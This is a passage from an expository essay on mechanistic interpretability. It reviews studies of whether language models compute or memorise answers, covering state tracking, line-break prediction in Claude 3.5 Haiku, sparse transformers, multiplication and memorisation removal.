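Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings are allowed. They argue that the choice of mappings should depend on what the explanation is for, and that generalisation and prediction are the best guides. By their criteria, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. In the base-digit network, the vector at D's position carries the result of the division, but the output positions don't use it.

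Testing a mapping on new inputs can expose some false explanations. The flexible mappings in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* did badly on sentences with names the mappings had not been trained on. But the false carry worked on sums kept out of its training data, so testing on new inputs of the same kind may not be enough. Predicting the result of a different experiment, such as removing the feature or copying it into another task, is a more demanding test.

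Compact proofs rule out false guarantees, but they are hard to obtain for large models. They also don't necessarily identify a single algorithm, because two explanations could support equally good guarantees.

When several explanations pass every test, researchers can limit themselves to what those explanations share. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a way to test whether two models share an explanation without first specifying that explanation. The method creates variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then compares the internal vectors of the models and their variants. A score near 1 means the comparison does not distinguish the two models.

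On the task with John and Mary, pairs of models from the same family, GPT-2 or Pythia, averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other. Pairs with one model from each family scored only 0.13. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families use different circuits. But the method relies on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and Mahale's results suggest that this can depend on how researchers searched for the circuit.

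### Does "it computes" need a unique algorithm?

Evidence that rules out lookup is enough to show that a network computes its answers, even if several algorithms fit the network. The evidence for XOR doesn't rule out lookup, because the formula "a without b, or b without a" lists the two inputs for which the answer is true, which makes it a small lookup table written as logic. With only four possible inputs, storing the answers differs little from computing them.

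The evidence rules out lookup for modular addition. None of the competing accounts of how the networks add describes a table of pairs. The networks also succeed on pairs they weren't trained on, which counts against such a table and doesn't depend on any mapping of their internals. The networks that find the largest of four numbers are too small to hold a table of answers.

The evidence from Llama's calendar questions depends more on the mappings, because Meta hasn't published the model's training text and researchers can't be sure which questions were new to it. A list of all the questions would also easily fit in the model's 8 billion weights. The case against lookup therefore depends mainly on the 28 neurons and the swaps, especially swaps between tasks.

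Knowing that a model computes its answers isn't enough to predict its mistakes. For example, nobody knows yet whether Llama uses a small table or a general method to convert its sums into months. A model with a table that stops at 36 should fail when asked what month is fifty months after August, while a model with a general method should still be able to answer.

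## How far the cases speak for larger models and broader tasks

People mostly use language models for writing, programming and answering questions, not for clock-style addition or continuing repeated sequences of random tokens. Whether we can learn anything about that wider use from the cases so far depends partly on how researchers chose those cases.

### How researchers choose the cases

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for more research on the algorithms inside language models. They say a suitable task must be complex enough to support specific hypotheses about the algorithm, and researchers must already know the right answers and the strategies that produce them. Their example is finding a route through a set of linked points, a problem with several standard search methods.

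This advice is sensible because known mathematics helped make the earlier checks possible. But it means that researchers mostly study tasks with a short, known algorithm, rather than tasks like deciding whether a joke suits a wedding speech, for which nobody has one.

Researchers also choose which results to present. Lindsey and colleagues left the less clear cases out of their attribution graphs, and Zhong and colleagues did the same in their map of the Clock and the Pizza.

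The published cases still show that language models can contain clean algorithms, but because they are selected examples, they can't show what share of a model's work consists of such algorithms. Evidence from other tasks helps in estimating that share, especially where researchers looked for a known mechanism in a new setting and didn't find it.

### Tracking shuffled objects

Following a story or a computer program often means keeping track of things that change. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with a longer version of the permutation task. Their models read up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and gave the order of the objects after each one. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, which gives about 10^208 sequences of 100 shuffles, far too many for a model to store an answer for each. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M,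 a small model already trained on ordinary text, which was then trained further on 900,000 sequences.

The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one at a time. If each took one layer, 100 shuffles would need about 100 layers, and Pythia-160M has 12. But shuffles can also combine with each other before anyone applies them to the objects:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄).

A model can use this to combine shuffles in groups. At the eighth shuffle, one layer combines shuffles 7 and 8, the next adds the combined effect of 5 and 6, and a third adds the combined effect of 1 to 4. The number of shuffles covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

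Some models seemed to add a shortcut. Any shuffle can be made from a series of two-object swaps, and for a given shuffle the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. By counting the odd shuffles, a model can rule out half of the possible final orders without following any object. It then uses grouping to choose among the rest. Li and colleagues call this the parity-associative algorithm.

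To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, starting at the first position and extending the copied stretch step by step. In deeper layers, they had to copy exponentially longer stretches to restore the original answer, as grouping predicts. Probes for the final order also became accurate at an exponential rate with each layer. In the models with the shortcut, probes could detect from early layers whether the total was odd or even, and some attention heads attended mainly to odd shuffles. They found no sign that any model applied the shuffles one by one. They caution that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it.

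Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, then failed abruptly. Models without the shortcut generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than models with it. In models with the shortcut, the odd-or-even part stayed correct at lengths where the full order was wrong. Both methods are computations, but neither worked at every length.

As with the Clock and the Pizza, small differences in training, sometimes just the order of the examples, could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative one if they had first trained on text and the other if they had not. Model size made little difference, so MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) suggests that larger models such as GPT-4.1 would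 behave similarly if they had the same extra training.

That training was unusually helpful because it gave the right order after every shuffle. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) rewrote the task as Python sessions in which variables swap values. Transformers learned to follow the swaps only when the text revealed the values often, which ordinary code rarely does.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels. In programming terms, a variable can get a value once, get a new value later, change based on its old value (x = x + 5), or take its value from another variable (x = y). Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, their accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer, and it was close to zero on the hardest problems. Transformers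 trained directly on the hardest level failed to learn it even at the lengths used in training. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' success on shuffles of five objects, which belong to the same level, although differences in training may explain it.

### Boxes described in English

Li and colleagues left open whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested models that had no extra training on the task. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

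CodeLlama-13B seems to gather information about a box when it is asked about that box, rather than updating the contents of every box as it reads. If it updated every box, probes at the final word should be able to find each object's box. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

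Groups of attention heads in the model find the objects relevant to that box in the text and raise their logits, much as induction heads copy a word. The model doesn't seem to work through the changes to the box layer by layer. If it did, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but both were easiest to read in about the same layers.

When an object is removed from a box, the model marks it with a tag that makes it less likely as an answer in general, not just for the box it left. This tag could cause mistakes if the text later put the same object in another box. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of failure from this mechanism and then confirmed them. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem.

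Tang and colleagues suspect that their result differs from Li and colleagues' because the text names each object, so the model can retrieve it without following every step. This result matters more for broader claims about computation than another success would. The task seems to require step-by-step updating, and a small model can learn a systematic method for a similar task, but the larger models mostly retrieved information from context and applied a rough correction.

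### Counting characters to the end of a line

Outside arithmetic, the best-explained computation in a commercial model is predicting line breaks. Many documents, such as old emails and source code, limit each line to a fixed number of characters. To predict a line break, a model needs the length of the current line, the document's usual line length, and the length of the next word. None of these lengths is written in the text, and the model receives tokens rather than characters.

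Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

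The model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They start from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and correct for unusually long or short ones.
2. Other heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines. The model represents both as positions along curves. Each head rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other when the current line is a certain distance from its limit.
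3. Late in the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The second step needs several heads because a single head's output is ambiguous. For example, one head gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The other heads' outputs change most at different distances, so the summed outputs distinguish all the relevant cases.

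The count lies mostly in six directions of the residual stream, which capture 95% of the variation between the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the vector in those directions with the average for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed to match the new count. Removing these directions greatly increased the loss where a new line was due, but had little effect on it elsewhere.

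They also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminium diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a new line, even though the line's length was the same. Most of the 180 other character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly related to code.

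The line-breaking case is good evidence of computation in a large model trained on ordinary text. The model handled widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the intermediate quantities affect its answer. The case also shows that researchers can find a mechanism without starting from a known algorithm, because they didn't know in advance which quantities to look for. They made little progress with probes and patching, but an attribution graph then led them to the features for line length.

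Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words of more than one token. They call their geometric account "an existence proof more than a general recipe". They also recommend studying tasks that are common in training and that the model does well, because such tasks probably have clearer mechanisms. Following this advice should help researchers find mechanisms, but it makes the findings less representative.

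### Networks with most of their weights at zero

Researchers can train a model whose circuits are easier to read, instead of looking for tasks with readable circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

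The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code. Removing just the circuit made the model much worse at the task.

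The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

A circuit for closing lists in Python is less exact. A list within a list has to end with two square brackets instead of one. The model estimates the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose it writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.20, so the model correctly writes two. Among 40 tokens they give 0.05, so it writes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause this mistake and found that they did. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar shortcut.

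Gao and colleagues fully examined only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers have not managed to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than leading models have.

They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra components that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

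*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that people could describe the role of a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, a far larger share than in an ordinary model. Readable weights therefore seem to depend heavily on training models to be sparse, and the cost of that training gives the companies that build leading models little reason to adopt it.

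### Multiplication that ordinary training misses

The small networks show that a transformer can hold an algorithm, but Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that training may fail to find one. They trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer from right to left, without writing out intermediate steps.

Let a₀ be the last digit of the first number, a₁ the one before it, and so on, with b₀, b₁ and so on for the second number. For the digit of the answer at position k, the usual method is

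total at k = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from k − 1.

The last digit of each total goes into the answer, and the rest is carried into the next total. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2 × 4 = 8, then 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the 16 products of digits, because the products for the digits to its right affect it through the carry.

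After ordinary training, the network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. It learned the three rightmost digits and the leftmost one, but never the four in between. A 12-layer network did no better. Size may still help. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion weights reached 95%.

The same two-layer design got every test answer right when it was trained differently. The training examples included written working at first, and the researchers removed a little more of it in each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. In this network, first-layer heads collect pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier positions, and second-layer heads fetch the products needed for each digit of the answer. The network also represents digits with Fourier features of periods 2, 5 and 10,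 as larger models do for addition. The failed network showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

Bai and colleagues conclude that a network in ordinary training gets stuck before it learns to combine information from distant digits. To test this, they trained a network without written working but with the extra goal of predicting the total at each position. It got 99% of the answers right.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the format instead. If the products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 weights is enough. Under both explanations, a transformer trained in the ordinary way on numbers written in a line doesn't easily learn the method.

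If a model's design allows it to learn an algorithm, or if it gets most of the digits right, that doesn't necessarily mean it has learned the algorithm. Current AI systems can still multiply by writing out their working or using a calculator.

### Removing memorised text also damages arithmetic

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the weights that a model uses to recite memorised text. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. Average curvature is high in directions that many inputs rely on, and low in directions that matter only for reciting particular passages, because most inputs don't use those.

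They removed low-curvature directions from three of the 32 MLP layers in OLMo-2 7B, then compared the model's performance with what it had been before:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

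In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model had memorised its sums, or because precise calculation needs specialised directions that other tasks rarely use. Their method can't distinguish the two, because it measures how widely the model uses a direction, not what the direction does. Most text contains no sums, so even a mechanism that computes sums could have low average curvature. The 28 neurons that Llama uses for sums and calendar questions might score much like stored text on this measure.

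The model's mistakes could help show whether it calculates sums or looks them up, since partly right answers fit a damaged calculation better than a lost table of sums. The answer 220 has the correct first and last digits, but one example is weak evidence, and a count of such errors over thousands of sums would be more useful. For now, the result is a reason not to generalise between logic and arithmetic, since the two evidently depend on different parts of the model.

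### Proofs that nobody had written before

AI systems have now proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and computers have checked some of the proofs step by step. Looking up a stored answer can't explain these proofs, because there was no answer to store. Block's imaginary programmers would have had to find such a proof themselves before they could put it in their table. Merullo and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that models' successes on new and difficult tasks count strongly against memorisation as a full explanation of what they do.

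A new proof by an AI system shows that the system can reach a result that was not in its training data, on a problem far harder than adding two numbers, but it doesn't show how the system reached it. A verified circuit for adding months shows some of the steps, but only for a task that most adults can do in their heads.

The proofs also come from systems that write at length over many forward passes and can often use software to reject mistakes. Even if each forward pass only retrieved a plausible next step from similar proofs in the training data, the whole system might find a new proof by trying many steps and discarding those that fail. The system would then be computing, but showing that any single forward pass did so would still require evidence from inside the model.

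Nobody has yet explained the internal steps behind such a proof as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues explained modular addition. The new proofs have widened the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Barez and colleagues call this the interpretability gap and warn that it may widen as models grow.

### Whether the small cases will scale

Researchers disagree about what to expect as they study harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that large and small models may share the same basic circuits, in which case researchers could learn from small models what to look for in large ones, or that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

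Findings from small models have led to successful predictions about larger ones, which is the best reason for optimism. Researchers studied induction heads and Fourier features in very small networks, then found them in models with billions of weights. The bracket mistake that Gao and colleagues predicted from a sparse model also occurred in ordinary ones. Tools have improved too, as the line-break study shows. On this view, the small cases are like the first genes that biologists understood, which were unusually simple but let them learn methods they could use on others.

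One reason for pessimism is that some tasks may have no short explanation for any tool to find. Addition has one because it is simple, but choosing a promising step in a proof may depend on thousands of weak clues, with no rule that summarises them. Even for short sums, the explanations became less exact as the models grew. Tang and colleagues' results with boxes also suggest that a mechanism from a small model may not appear in a large one, even when the task looks similar.

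Both sides could be right about different tasks. They disagree mainly about how much of a model people will be able to explain. The pessimistic view doesn't imply that models look up their answers, because a model can calculate an answer in a way that nobody can describe briefly.

A less selective study could provide better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work that grouped the predictions of a 70-million-weight model into clusters of similar skills, with line-break prediction among the top 400. Researchers could pick clusters at random from such a list, spend the same effort on each and publish the failures as well as the successes. That would give a first estimate of how often a model's skills have a mechanism that people can verify.
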